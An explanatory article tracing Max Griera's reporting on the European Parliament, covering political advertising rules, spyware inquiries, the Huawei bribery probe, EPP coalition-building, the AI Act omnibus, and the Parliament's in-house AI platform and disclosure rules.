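# Max Griera's reporting on AI and technology in the European Parliament

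## Griera's career and the Euractiv years, 2023 to 2024

Max Griera is a political reporter who covers the European Parliament for POLITICO Europe, a Brussels news organisation. Griera studied EU law and sociology at Maastricht University, then worked at Euractiv, a Brussels outlet that specialises in EU affairs. According to Talking Biz News, a trade site that covered POLITICO's hire in July 2024, Griera wrote about EU politics and institutions there. Griera also wrote stories and coordinated correspondents for The Capitals, Euractiv's daily morning newsletter.

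Griera covers the European Parliament and the people in it, and is not a technology reporter. *EU Parliament continues sidelining Irish Gaelic and Maltese languages*, which Griera wrote for Euractiv, is about how the Parliament treats two of the EU's official languages. Griera's work for POLITICO is similar. *EU Parliament chief seeks probe into Russia-friendly lawmaker* (Griera, 2026) covers a disciplinary matter inside the chamber. Technology becomes part of such a beat when it directly involves the Parliament, as with the 2025 Huawei investigation and EPGenAI Hub, the in-house AI platform described in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs* (Stanciuc, 2026).

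Little of Griera's work from the Euractiv years can be traced. The story about Irish and Maltese, for instance, is easy to find because Cyrus Engerer, then a Maltese member of the European Parliament (MEP), linked to it on a personal website. Politicians keep the stories that suit them, so stories found this way are not a fair sample of a reporter's work, and counting Griera's by subject would be pointless.

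Two Euractiv stories from the autumn of 2023 come closest to technology. One, from 30 October, was about a proposal for a second parliamentary inquiry into spyware, and the other, from 7 November, was about new rules on political advertising. Both fit Griera's beat, EU institutions, but it is hard to confirm from outside Euractiv who wrote them. A magazine that retold the spyware story credited Euractiv and named no reporter. The stories are better evidence of what the beat involved than of what Griera personally wrote.

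### How the EU makes a law

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes almost all EU laws. The Parliament and the Council (ministers from the 27 national governments) each work out a position on the proposal. Their negotiators then meet, with the Commission present, in sessions called trilogues. If they reach a deal, the Parliament and the Council must still adopt the same text before it becomes law.

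The AI omnibus, a 2026 amendment of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, shows the sequence. The Commission published its proposal on 19 November 2025, and by February 2026 the Council had settled its position while the Parliament was still preparing to vote on its own (Niestadt, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Trilogues could begin only after that vote. The Parliament then approved the amended text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026). The process took seven months, which is quick by EU standards; the advertising rules took more than two years.

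Committees do most of the Parliament's detailed work. A committee appoints one MEP as rapporteur to draft the Parliament's position and lead its team in the trilogues. MEPs sit in political groups, which bring together members from different countries who share an outlook and usually vote together. In *Europe after the elections*, Kaczyński (2024) counted eight groups in the chamber elected that year, three of them on the right or far right. The largest group, the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), is well short of a majority, so every law needs a coalition, and a reporter on this beat spends a good deal of time finding out who is talking to whom.

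The Parliament's major weakness is that it cannot propose laws, though it can heavily amend or reject the Commission's proposals. If MEPs want a law and the Commission does not, they can only ask for it, complain and investigate. The Commission proposed the advertising rules but refused to propose rules on spyware.

### The political advertising rules

The deal that Euractiv covered on 7 November 2023 was reached late the previous evening. *Political advertising in the EU*, a guide by the German Green MEP Alexandra Geese, traces the law to the Brexit referendum and the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy used data taken from millions of Facebook users without their knowledge for political campaigns. Everyone who walks past a political poster can see it, including opponents, but an online advertisement can target a few thousand people for their presumed fears without anyone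 else learning that it exists or who paid for it.

The negotiators agreed on four main measures. The first bars sponsors from outside the EU from buying political advertising in the three months before an election or referendum. According to the Council's account of the deal, reprinted as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Transparency and targeting of political advertising*, companies may not provide advertising services to such sponsors in that period. Placing the ban on sellers is the practical approach, since EU authorities can reach an advertising platform that does business in Europe much more easily than a front company in a third country. Member states may keep stricter rules.

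The rules allow a platform to use personal data to target political advertisements online only if it collected the data from the person concerned and that person gave explicit, separate consent to this use. A general "accept all" does not meet the consent requirement, and platforms may not use profiles bought from data brokers. The rules ban profiling based on sensitive categories such as ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation or political opinion, even with consent. They also ban the use of minors' data, a provision that the Parliament added.

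Every political advertisement must be clearly labelled as such, and citizens must be able to find out who financed it, where that sponsor is established, how much the sponsor paid and where the money came from. The Commission must also set up a public repository that holds all online political advertisements, and the information about them, for up to seven years. According to *Political advertising*, the European Parliament's press release on the deal, MEPs insisted on the repository. It lets journalists, researchers and rival campaigns look up advertisements they did not see. Repeated violations can bring periodic penalties, and sanctions can reach 6% of an advertising provider's annual income or turnover, the same ceiling as in the Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on online platforms.

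The Parliament and the Council described the scope of their deal slightly differently. The Parliament said the rules cover only paid advertisements, while the Council said they also cover advertisements that a party prepares in-house as part of a campaign, even though no money changes hands for the work. Both said that journalism and personal opinions are excluded. But the Council's definition also includes messages designed to influence "a legislative or regulatory process", so a charity or trade association campaigning about a bill can be a political advertiser too.

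Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, warned that such a broad definition could discourage platforms from complying, and noted that Google had announced plans to stop serving political advertisements in the EU. This is awkward for a transparency law, because a repository can only hold the advertisements that platforms agree to run, and campaigners who lose a legal channel may turn to unpaid posts and influencers, where there is less to inspect. But Liberties also found that under the old arrangement, the advertisement archives Google and Meta ran themselves gave too little information.

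The timing of the deal mattered at least as much as its content, because Europeans were due to elect a new Parliament seven months later, in June 2024. According to the European Parliament's *Towards new rules on transparency and targeting of political advertising*, the regulation entered into force on 9 April 2024, but most of it took effect only on 10 October 2025. One rule applied in time for the election, barring providers from refusing customers solely because of where in the EU they lived or were established. This helped European parties, which campaign across borders from an office in one country. The ban on foreign sponsors, the targeting limits and the labels all came too late. After the final vote in February 2024, the rapporteur, Sandro Gozi of the liberal Renew group, could only urge the big platforms to apply the rules early, according to the European Parliament's *Transparency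 and Targeting of Political Advertising*.

### The proposal for a second spyware inquiry

Spyware such as Pegasus gives its operator access to a phone's messages, location and often its microphone. Pegasus is the best-known product of this kind, and the Israeli company NSO Group makes it and sells it to governments. After reports that European governments had used it against their own critics, the Parliament set up a committee of inquiry in 2022, known as PEGA, with 38 members and an initial mandate of twelve months. According to EU Monitor's *Committee of Inquiry to investigate the use of the Pegasus*, the committee's task included finding out whether governments such as Hungary's and Poland's had used the software for political purposes against journalists, politicians and lawyers.

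As a committee of inquiry, PEGA could collect evidence and make recommendations but not write laws. It finished its report in May 2023, and the whole Parliament took up its recommendations in June. According to the European Parliament's *Pegasus spyware inquiry* (2023), these included EU standards for law enforcement and thorough, neutral investigations of suspected abuse. Whether they were carried out then depended on the Commission.

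In a fifteen-page reply, the Commission said that it had no power to propose legislation on the matter and offered non-legislative measures. Euractiv saw the reply and asked MEPs about it, and The European Conservative's *EU Parliament Wants Further Spyware Investigation* reported their comments. Sophie in 't Veld, the Dutch liberal who had been PEGA's rapporteur, said that the text "does not qualify as a response" and wanted a new committee in place before the June 2024 elections, partly so that the Parliament could keep watching for misuse.

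The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and a government caught using spyware will nearly always cite national security as the reason. If that claim is enough to exclude EU law, the Commission was right and had little to propose. Saskia Bricmont, a Green MEP, told Euractiv that the Commission did have the competence but lacked the political will. Her argument has some merit. PEGA's own mandate rested on suspected breaches of EU law, in particular the Charter of Fundamental Rights and data protection rules, and a government cannot make the surveillance of an opposition politician a security matter just by calling it one. Still, any particular spyware law might not have survived a court challenge, and the Commission would have had to defend it.

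MEPs who thought the reply was poor disagreed about what to do next. Jeroen Lenaers of the EPP, who had chaired PEGA, and several other members preferred to keep pressing the Commission on the existing recommendations. According to The European Conservative, a new committee needed the support of only a quarter of the Parliament. It is less clear what a second committee could have achieved. The first had already established a good deal about Spain, Greece, Poland, Hungary and Cyprus. Its recommendations had stalled because the Commission would not legislate, and a second report would also have depended on the Commission to act.

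The best argument for continuing was that new cases kept appearing. In October 2023 Amnesty International reported that someone had used posts on X to target dozens of people and institutions with Predator, a rival to Pegasus. The targets included Roberta Metsola, the Parliament's president. Amnesty suspected the Vietnamese authorities. Someone had also infected the phone of Galina Timchenko, an exiled Russian journalist, with Pegasus while she was in Germany. The Parliament was itself a target while it decided whether to investigate, which makes the story more important than a typical dispute over committees.

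In November the Parliament did roughly what Lenaers had wanted. It adopted a non-binding resolution, by 425 votes to 108 with 23 abstentions, that criticised the Commission's inaction and asked for legislation without delay. MEPs also asked the Commission to assess by the end of that month whether five countries met the conditions for continuing to use spyware. *Spyware*, the Parliament's press release on the vote, describes the progress of national investigations. Two Greek intelligence officials faced criminal charges, although the case had suddenly moved to another prosecutor. A Spanish inquiry had stopped because Israel did not cooperate.

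### The AI Act and the missing bylines

While these stories ran, the biggest technology file in Brussels was the AI Act, which negotiators agreed in December 2023 and which became law in 2024. The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* describes it as the world's first law on AI, which is fair if narrower rules such as China's are excluded. The Act mostly regulates AI according to how it is used. It bans a few practices, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Systems for "high-risk" uses, such as sifting job applications, must meet strict requirements for testing, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots must disclose that they are machines. Most other uses face few or no requirements.

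General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, do not fit well into a scheme based on use, because the same model can write a poem or sift job applications. The Act therefore gives their developers separate duties, with extra ones for the most capable models. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises these developers, who can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. National authorities handle much of the remaining supervision. The AI omnibus has since postponed the high-risk duties, some of which were due to start in August 2026. They will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into other products, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Digital omnibus on AI agreement*.

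A search found no articles by Griera on the negotiation of the AI Act, the code of practice, the AI Office or Spain's AI regulator, the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA). AESIA is based in A Coruña and supervises high-risk systems under the Act. La Moncloa's *Escrivá* (2024), a Spanish government announcement, marked the start of its operations in June 2024, days after Ignasi Belda was appointed its first director general. The closest article found, Griera's *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws* (2026), came much later and concerns MEPs' own use of AI.

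Euractiv followed the AI Act closely. It had a separate technology team, whose podcast, *The Tech Brief*, devoted an episode to the law during negotiations. Luca Bertuzzi, the technology editor, oversaw four reporters in Brussels, Paris and Berlin, according to MLex, the news service that Bertuzzi later joined. Bertuzzi's team may have done all the reporting on the Act. But reporters at small outlets often cover subjects outside their own desks, and the record of Griera's work is patchy, so Euractiv's archive could well contain a story or two on the Act under Griera's name.

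## Technology companies and party alliances in the Parliament, 2025

On 9 January 2025, Elon Musk hosted Alice Weidel, leader of the far-right Alternative for Germany, for a live conversation on X, the social network he owns. The next day, Griera and his POLITICO colleague Eliza Gkritsi published a profile of Fidias Panayiotou, a Cypriot YouTuber who sits in the Parliament as an independent, and portrayed him as Musk's man there. Moreira (2025), writing for the Portuguese youth group EuroDefense-Jovem, soon cited the profile in an essay warning about Musk's interference in EU institutions.

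Panayiotou had once spent months outside Twitter's headquarters in San Francisco hoping to meet Musk, who hugged him in January 2023. According to *Fidias Panayiotou* (2025), a summary of the profile by the Greek outlet Pagenews, as an MEP he argued for lighter regulation of online content, proposed cutting the EU's staff by 80%, much as Musk had done at Twitter, and suggested that Ukraine needed no further support. Musk often shared Panayiotou's posts with a very large audience.

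All of this evidence was public, so the profile was easy to check but limited in what it could prove. Posts and reposts show that two people agree and that one promotes the other, but not that Musk asked for anything. Cyprus Mail's *Fidias denies being Elon Musk's puppet* (2025) reported that Panayiotou denied being anyone's puppet in a video on 23 January, saying of Musk that "we didn't chat in person or via text". Musk could give Panayiotou an audience but not a majority in the chamber, where independent MEPs have little power because they have no group to line up votes or bargain for a rapporteur's job.

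De Calan, however, counted dozens of other Musk admirers in the chamber, most of them on the hard right, in *'Mini-Musks' channel tech titan in EU Parliament*, a report for the news agency AFP. De Calan also called Musk the "unspoken target" of a debate planned for later that month on enforcing the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and the largest ones to limit wider risks such as election manipulation. The EU can punish violations with heavy fines or block a platform, according to DW's *EU regulators take a hard look at Elon Musk and X* (2025).

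MEPs held the debate on 21 January, the day after Donald Trump's inauguration. Its official title, in the European Parliament's *Verbatim report of proceedings of 21 January 2025* (2025), refers to "foreign interference and biased algorithms" but does not name Musk. MEPs spoke for more than three hours and directed much of their anger at the Commission for failing to act, according to Agence Europe's *Faced with excesses of Elon Musk and X, MEPs condemn Commission’s inaction*. They could do little more than criticise, because the Commission enforces the Digital Services Act against the largest platforms. It issued its first fine under the Act, against X, in December 2025. A month later MEPs were preparing to debate X again because users were making sexual images of women and children with its chatbot, Grok, according to the European Parliament's *Tackling AI deepfakes and sexual exploitation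 on social media* (2026).

### The Huawei bribery investigation

On 13 March 2025 Belgian police searched 21 addresses in Belgium and Portugal and sealed two offices in the Parliament. Roussi, Braun and Griera (2025) reported the raids the same day in *Huawei bribery scandal rocks EU Parliament*. Their main evidence was strong because the prosecutors spoke on the record. A spokesperson listed preliminary charges of active corruption, forgery and money laundering, and the prosecutors' office later said that the alleged bribery would have benefited Huawei, the Chinese technology company. A former Huawei lobbyist also told the reporters of "huge pressure to reach out to lawmakers", which explains why Huawei lobbied so hard but is not evidence of bribery, since lobbying is legal.

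The Parliament was still recovering from Qatargate, the 2022 scandal over alleged bribes from Qatar. In the Huawei case, the suspected payments went back to 2021, according to OCCRP's *Belgian-Led Raids Target Huawei Bribery Scheme in EU Parliament* (2025). Within a week of the raids, prosecutors had charged four people with active corruption and involvement in a criminal organisation, and a fifth with money laundering. Reuters' *Five charged in European Parliament Huawei bribery probe* did not name them because prosecutors had withheld their names.

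Part of the inquiry concerns a letter that eight MEPs signed in 2021. According to Telegrafi's *European Parliament lifts immunity of Italian MEP under investigation for corruption*, it urged the Commission not to ban foreign equipment from Europe's 5G mobile networks on national security grounds. MEPs often sign such letters, which are not binding, and this one matters to the investigators only if someone paid for it. A POLITICO story, reposted as Comsure's *Huawei bribery scandal*, reported that all eight signatories were under investigation, but noted that a request to lift an MEP's immunity does not necessarily mean wrongdoing.

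In May, POLITICO reported that Belgian intelligence had bugged a box where Huawei entertained MEPs, which the company rented at the stadium of the football club RSC Anderlecht. Agents had also listened to one of Huawei's top lobbyists, including in his car. It is unclear whether Griera worked on this story or the one about the letter.

Mezha's *Belgium tapped stadium to spy on Huawei lobbying in European Parliament* reports that three people familiar with the investigation confirmed the bugging. Anonymous sources are normal in a story about surveillance, but they leave readers relying on POLITICO's judgement. The evidence that Huawei rented the box is stronger. Lovin Malta's *Belgian Agents ‘Bugged Football Stadium’ To Spy On Huawei’s MEP Lobbying Attempts* reports that the club confirmed the rental, which covered the 2024/25 season and cost about €50,000. Many companies rent boxes at football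 grounds, and watching a match from one does not show that an MEP sold a vote.

Belgian prosecutors asked the Parliament to lift the immunity of four politicians in the Huawei case. Huawei and all four politicians deny wrongdoing, according to the news report *Belgian prosecutors want European Parliament to lift several lawmakers' immunity*. Investigators cannot compel an MEP to testify without the Parliament's permission (The Next Web, 2026), so how far the case can go largely depends on these requests.

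The federal prosecutor signed the four requests to lift MEPs' immunity in April 2025, but the Legal Affairs Committee did not vote on them until 3 June 2026. *Huawei Scandal* (Freund, 2026) says the committee rejected three of the four. Daniel Freund is a Green MEP who accused colleagues of trying to block the prosecutors, so he is hardly neutral. The Next Web's *EU Parliament strips immunity from senior Italian MEP in Huawei bribery probe* says the committee had also voted to lift the immunity of two of the others. Freund's version is more likely, since he was writing the day after the vote and The Next Web's own report from that day also said the protections would stay in place.

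Later that month the full Parliament voted by secret ballot, 344 to 234 with 25 abstentions, to lift the immunity of the fourth MEP, an Italian member of the EPP. In its decision, the European Parliament (2026) recorded the prosecutor's claim that a criminal organisation had existed to influence EU decisions, using the word "allegedly" throughout. As of June 2026 the MEP faced no charges. The Next Web reported that investigators were interested in around 15 current and former MEPs, and that the alleged bribes included up to €25,500 in cash, football tickets and trips to China. Published counts of the people charged range from four to eight.

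### The EPP's two majorities

Griera's most sustained run of stories in late 2025 was about two laws that have little to do with technology. One makes large companies report on their environmental footprint, and the other makes them look for harm to people and the environment in their supply chains. The Commission had proposed cutting both back in an "omnibus", a single package that amends several laws at once. Most members of the Parliament were willing to cut something, but they fought over how much to cut and whose votes the EPP would use to pass the cuts.

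The EPP could choose its partners because it could form a majority with groups on either side. In November 2025 the Parliament had 719 members, so 360 votes made a majority if everyone voted. The EPP had 188 members, going by the figures in HowTheyVote.eu's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements*. With its traditional partners, the centre-left Socialists and Democrats and the liberals of Renew, it could reach 399. With the three groups to its right (the European Conservatives and Reformists, the Patriots for Europe and Europe of Sovereign Nations), it could reach 378. The Socialists had no such choice, because even with Renew, the Greens and The Left they had only 310.

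A second possible majority gives the EPP leverage even when it goes unused, because the centrists know that if they refuse a deal they may get a worse one. Gros and Griera (2025), in *Socialists cave to center-right demands to slash EU green rules*, reported an example on 8 October, when the Socialists and Renew gave in after the EPP threatened to work with the far right instead. Jörgen Warborn, the EPP's lead negotiator, told POLITICO that without the centrists "there is also another majority to build with". The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, distinguishes the far right's direct effect on votes from its indirect effect on what centrist parties are willing to support, and the October deal was a clear case of the indirect effect.

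MEPs rejected the deal in its first vote in the full chamber on 22 October, by 318 votes to 309 with 34 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs to vote on simplified sustainability and due diligence rules in November*. Party leaders had agreed to the compromise but could not get enough of their own members to vote for it. The EPP then had to offer the centrists more or seek support from the right.

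On 7 November, Griera, Gros and Munster (2025) reported in *EU’s biggest political group bets on far-right support to cut green rules* that the EPP appeared to have chosen to work with the right. Manfred Weber, the group's president, had told an EPP leaders' meeting that week that the group would aim for a right-wing majority. Three days later, Griera and Gros (2025), in *EU Parliament’s centrists scramble to cut far right out of green rules*, described a Plan A with the centrists and a Plan B with the far right. The Socialists, Renew and the Greens had offered to ease companies' duty to draw up climate transition plans if the law covered more companies. The EPP did not respond at first, and put forward amendments that matched what it had already agreed with far-right support. Two officials told the reporters that the centrist offer was nonetheless the current basis for talks.

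Plan B won on 13 November, when the Parliament voted by 382 to 249, with 13 abstentions, to exempt more companies from the rules and scrap the mandatory climate plans. The EPP and the three groups to its right supplied 342 of the votes in favour, enough to pass the proposal without the other 40. Semafor's *EU conservatives and far right team up to roll back climate rules* (2025), citing POLITICO, reported that this was the first time such an alliance had sent a major proposal into final negotiations.

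Dawn's *EU MPs back weakening of green business rules* reported that René Repasi, a Socialist, accused the EPP of having "torpedoed any middle-ground compromise". This is a bit unfair, since the EPP had made a deal with the centrists in October, which failed by nine votes. But the EPP was also slow to answer the centrists' second offer. The Patriots welcomed a "political shift", according to Brussels Signal's *‘EPP joins new right-wing majority’ in European Parliament, say Patriots* (2025). After talks with the governments, the Parliament approved the final law in December by 428 votes to 218.

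### Did the pattern hold for the AI omnibus?

The AI omnibus, which loosened and delayed parts of the AI Act, was an obvious place for the EPP to use its second majority again. This comparison is not Griera's, as no article by him on the omnibus has turned up. Pieter Haeck wrote POLITICO's report on the breakdown of talks in April, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown* (2026). At first the EPP did not need to choose between majorities, because the Parliament adopted its negotiating position on 26 March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with support from the far right to most of the Greens. The same day it approved talks on a law about deporting migrants by 389 to 206, with the EPP and the right in favour and most Socialists and Greens against. The European Parliament's *Results of roll-call votes* (2026) lists both votes, which show that the EPP used different majorities for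 different laws in a single sitting.

The trilogue of 28 April collapsed after twelve hours because negotiators could not agree on AI built into products such as medical devices and toys, which already have their own safety laws. The Parliament wanted to move these products largely out of the AI Act and the Council resisted, though The Star's *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that some governments also wanted an exemption. In Greens/EFA's *EPP stalls AI Omnibus negotiations with far right* (2026), the Green negotiator Kim van Sparrentak called the breakdown a "German EPP coup together with the far right". According to Bracy's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms*, Arba Kokalari, who led the talks for the EPP, said that the Parliament had given its negotiators a strong mandate to simplify the Act and that they needed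 more time. Kokalari had a point about the mandate, since van Sparrentak had voted for it in March and it allowed lighter duties for these products. But a mandate leaves negotiators free to decide how long to hold out, and trilogues have no roll-call votes to show who wanted to stall.

The deal that followed on 7 May made an exception only for machinery. The groups split very differently in the final vote on 16 June than in the one on green rules. The table shows each group's votes for and against and its abstentions in both votes, using figures from HowTheyVote.eu.

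| Group | Green rules, November 2025 | AI omnibus, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EPP | 172 / 1 / 1 | 167 / 0 / 1 |
| Socialists and Democrats | 15 / 109 / 0 | 114 / 4 / 11 |
| Renew | 17 / 46 / 1 | 57 / 0 / 11 |
| Greens | 0 / 47 / 0 | 35 / 2 / 9 |
| The Left | 0 / 40 / 0 | 8 / 31 / 2 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists | 71 / 0 / 0 | 13 / 0 / 62 |
| Patriots for Europe | 76 / 0 / 0 | 20 / 6 / 51 |
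| Europe of Sovereign Nations | 23 / 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 / 22 |
| No group | 8 / 6 / 11 | 9 / 14 / 5 |

Only 33 of the 423 votes in favour came from the three groups to the EPP's right. The Conservatives and Reformists abstained because they thought the law did too little to simplify the rules, and a motion by the Patriots to reject the deal failed by 468 votes to 135, according to Pisonero Hernández in *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The Council is the most likely reason for the difference from November 2025, when the EPP was settling only the Parliament's own position and a right-wing majority was enough. By May 2026 the EPP also needed the governments to agree, and votes from the Patriots could not make the governments exempt medical devices.

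## The Parliament's own use of AI, 2026

In July 2026, a few weeks after the Parliament approved the AI omnibus, Griera reported for POLITICO that the chamber was having trouble with AI use in its own offices. MEPs and their assistants were using public chatbots to write amendments, speeches and questions, and the administration was testing its own platform, EPGenAI Hub, to control the practice. Technology outlets soon retold the story, generally crediting POLITICO without naming a reporter.

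About 2,100 people, roughly 20% of the Parliament's staff, use AI every day, according to The Next Web's *The European Parliament is building its own AI*. That makes AI an ordinary office tool, but the figure is weak evidence about lawmaking because it doesn't separate people who summarise emails from people who draft laws. More worryingly, several committee chairs complained at a meeting that month that MEPs and assistants were relying on AI for legislative work. The signs were a surge in amendments that needed translating, recognisable drafting styles, and citations of laws that do not exist.

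The invented laws are the best evidence of chatbot use. A busy legislative period would also produce more amendments, and recognisable phrasing could come from lobbyists, who often send the same wording to many MEPs. But people rarely make up a law, whereas chatbots sometimes do, because they can write a plausible citation without checking that it refers to anything. It is hard to know how common this is, as nobody quoted in the accounts of Griera's report gave a figure.

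Even a few cases can create a lot of work. A chatbot writes an amendment in seconds, and then translators, lawyers and other MEPs' offices have to deal with it. Alessandro Chiocchetti, the Parliament's secretary-general and most senior official, later described an MEP who had asked ChatGPT for legal advice and got a wrong answer. The Parliament's lawyers spent two days proving it was wrong, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*.

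In a survey by COSAC (2026), a conference of the EU affairs committees of Europe's parliaments, the Italian Senate listed a related danger, procedural obstruction, among the possible misuses of AI. This is presumably because a bill's opponents could use AI to write huge numbers of amendments with almost no effort. Both French chambers already use AI to sort amendments, and Chiocchetti thought it could do the same in Brussels, though it might then be sorting amendments that another AI had written.

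### Where the models run

EPGenAI Hub lets users choose a model according to how sensitive their task is. Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, from the French company Mistral, run on the Parliament's own systems. ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet are more powerful but run on servers elsewhere.

The Parliament can run Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small on its own servers because their developers publish the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. If a parliamentary assistant enters a draft amendment into one of these models, the text stays on those servers. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models private, so using ChatGPT or Claude means sending the text to a machine that the company or a cloud provider controls.

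Before a trilogue, an MEP's office may have confidential notes on which points the Parliament would give up, and the governments it is negotiating with would want to see them. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* describes two other worries. Authorities in some countries can require an AI company to hand over user data, and a company might use what people upload to improve its models. A contract can forbid the second, but it offers little protection against a lawful government order.

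The weak point of the design is that users judge for themselves how sensitive a task is. The outside models are better, and people may well want them most for confidential drafts. Someone who pastes a draft law into the public version of ChatGPT today could make much the same mistake inside the Hub, though with a service that the Parliament had chosen and could set terms for.

It is also not entirely clear which models are used for sensitive work. *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Llama among the commercial tools for less sensitive work, which appears to contradict the July account. Both could be true, since cloud companies also host Llama for their customers. But a parliamentary assistant with a secret document needs to know which copy of Llama will receive it.

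### The archive chatbot and the disabled features

The Parliament had faced questions about control before. In October 2024 it chose Claude for Ask the EP Archives, a chatbot for public questions about its historical archive. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, obtained internal documents on the project and criticised it in *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025). The Parliament had tested Claude on only thirty questions, in French, and had records of comparing it with only one other company's model, Amazon's Titan. It had designed the system for researchers and archivists, then opened it to everyone without a risk assessment or a data protection impact assessment.

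The group's most memorable example is one of its weakest. It reported that Claude got the first president of the European Commission wrong, but then described the answer, "Robert Schuman 7", as naming the first president of the Parliament. Claude was wrong if the question was about the Commission, whose first president was Walter Hallstein. But Schuman is a fair answer if the question was about the Parliament, since he was the first president of the assembly that met from 1958 and later took that name. The group suspected the "7" came from the address of a Brussels café, but it could just as easily be a stray footnote number.

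The criticism of the safeguards is stronger. In its documents, the Parliament relied on Anthropic's "constitution", the written principles the company uses to train Claude, as assurance that the answers would respect human rights and privacy. A developer's description of its training is no substitute for testing the model. The Parliament also had no contract with Anthropic. It used Claude through Amazon's cloud, under a contract the Commission had signed with Amazon, and ICCL concluded that Amazon was in control. That conclusion is probably overstated for an archive of historical documents, where little is secret and researchers can look up the originals, but the same arrangement would be much harder to defend for draft laws.

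In February 2026 the Parliament disabled AI features, including writing tools and virtual assistants, on MEPs' tablets and other work devices, according to the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns*. POLITICO had seen the internal messages, but Computing's account of the story names no reporter, so there is no good reason to credit the story to Griera.

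The technical support desk explained that some features sent data to cloud services for tasks the device could do itself. Until it had worked out how much data the companies received, it considered it "safer to keep such features disabled". This was sensible, because a button that summarises an email can send a confidential message to another continent without the user realising it, and the Parliament could switch it off without disrupting email or calendars. But the measure covered only features on official devices, and the committee chairs' complaints five months later suggest that many people kept using public chatbots.

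In its answers to COSAC, due a week before the device decision, the Parliament said its main difficulties with AI included a lack of tools designed for parliamentary work and the lack of a formal AI policy, or difficulty adopting one. It had a dedicated AI team and had trained its staff, but not its MEPs. Only seven of the 36 parliaments and chambers that answered had trained both staff and members.

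### Can the Parliament do without American models?

The EU wants to rely less on foreign technology, an aim Brussels calls digital sovereignty. The Parliament had already replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant. Yet four of the five models listed in the July account of the Hub come from American companies, which The Next Web called an awkward contradiction.

Dependence on American companies is less awkward with Llama and GPT-OSS than with ChatGPT and Claude. Once the Parliament has its own copy of Llama or GPT-OSS, the American company that made it cannot read what goes into it or switch it off, and the Parliament depends on the company only for newer versions. The Parliament's press service said that the choice of models was under review, and that open-source and European models were becoming available through cloud providers the Commission had recently contracted. The Parliament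 would then still depend on the Commission's contracts, as it did for the archive, but fewer of the suppliers would be American.

On 12 November MEPs voted 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution calling for European AI tools to take priority, particularly inside the EU institutions, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026). Most of the Parliament's resolutions ask someone else to act, but the Parliament could carry out this part itself by dropping ChatGPT and Claude from the Hub. Unless the European alternatives are nearly as good, people who prefer those models would probably go back to the public versions, which the administration is building the Hub to prevent. The change would then strengthen sovereignty but weaken confidentiality.

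### Who has to disclose AI use

Under internal rules from April 2024, staff must label material they produce or modify with AI as "AI-assisted", according to TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’*. They must also keep sensitive information out of public AI tools. MEPs do not have to disclose that AI wrote an amendment, a question or a speech. The secretary-general can instruct staff, but MEPs answer to voters and follow rules that the Parliament adopts. It is less clear which rules cover MEPs' assistants, who do much of the drafting.

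The AI Act does little to close this gap. Article 50 sets transparency duties for providers of generative AI and for "deployers", the people and organisations that use it in their work. These duties are meant to let people identify AI-generated content, according to the European Parliament's account of a meeting on the law.

Suppose an MEP's assistant asks a chatbot to draft an amendment requiring toy manufacturers to keep records of safety complaints. The draft cites a directive that does not exist. The assistant corrects the citation and cuts a sentence, the MEP reads and signs the amendment, and the Parliament publishes it with the other amendments.

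Under Article 50 as adopted in 2024, the company that provides the chatbot must mark its output as AI-generated in a form that a machine can detect, though a mark in a short text may not survive editing. The MEP's office, as the deployer, must disclose that text is AI-generated only if it publishes the text to inform the public on matters of public interest. An amendment is a public document, but its purpose is to change a law, so this duty may not apply. Even if it does, the office is exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The assistant and the MEP have both reviewed this amendment, and the MEP has signed it, so the office almost certainly does not need to label it.

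The answer would be less certain if the MEP had submitted the chatbot's draft unread, because the exception depends on human review. Under the staff rules, a committee official who used the chatbot to draft the same words would have to label them, even after checking them carefully.

Brando Benifei, the Socialist MEP who led the Parliament's work on the AI Act, told POLITICO that the Parliament had not been immune to "AI slop", meaning poor material churned out with AI. He wanted MEPs to "lead by example" as the Act's transparency rules began to apply. In a case like the toy amendment, leading by example would mean going further than the Act requires.

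Barry Andrews, an Irish member of Renew, had a more basic objection. He said he understood why colleagues with heavy workloads used AI, but he considered questions, speeches and amendments "core democratic functions which voters elected us to perform". A label or a secure platform would not resolve that objection. By his standard, the Hub might even make matters worse, because it gives the practice official approval, and the Parliament promised that one of its workshops on the Hub would help staff "work smarter and faster".

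Andrews sets a high standard, given that MEPs have long signed text written by assistants, party advisers and lobbyists. Whether an MEP understands an amendment and can defend it seems more important than whether they wrote it. Disclosure would still help the lawyers decide which citations to check first. But if most offices use AI for something, most amendments will carry the label, and it will soon be of little use.

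### The rollout and the new guidelines

The Parliament had said the rollout could begin as early as September 2026. In early November Stanciuc still said the Parliament was building the Hub, and no launch announcement had turned up by early December.

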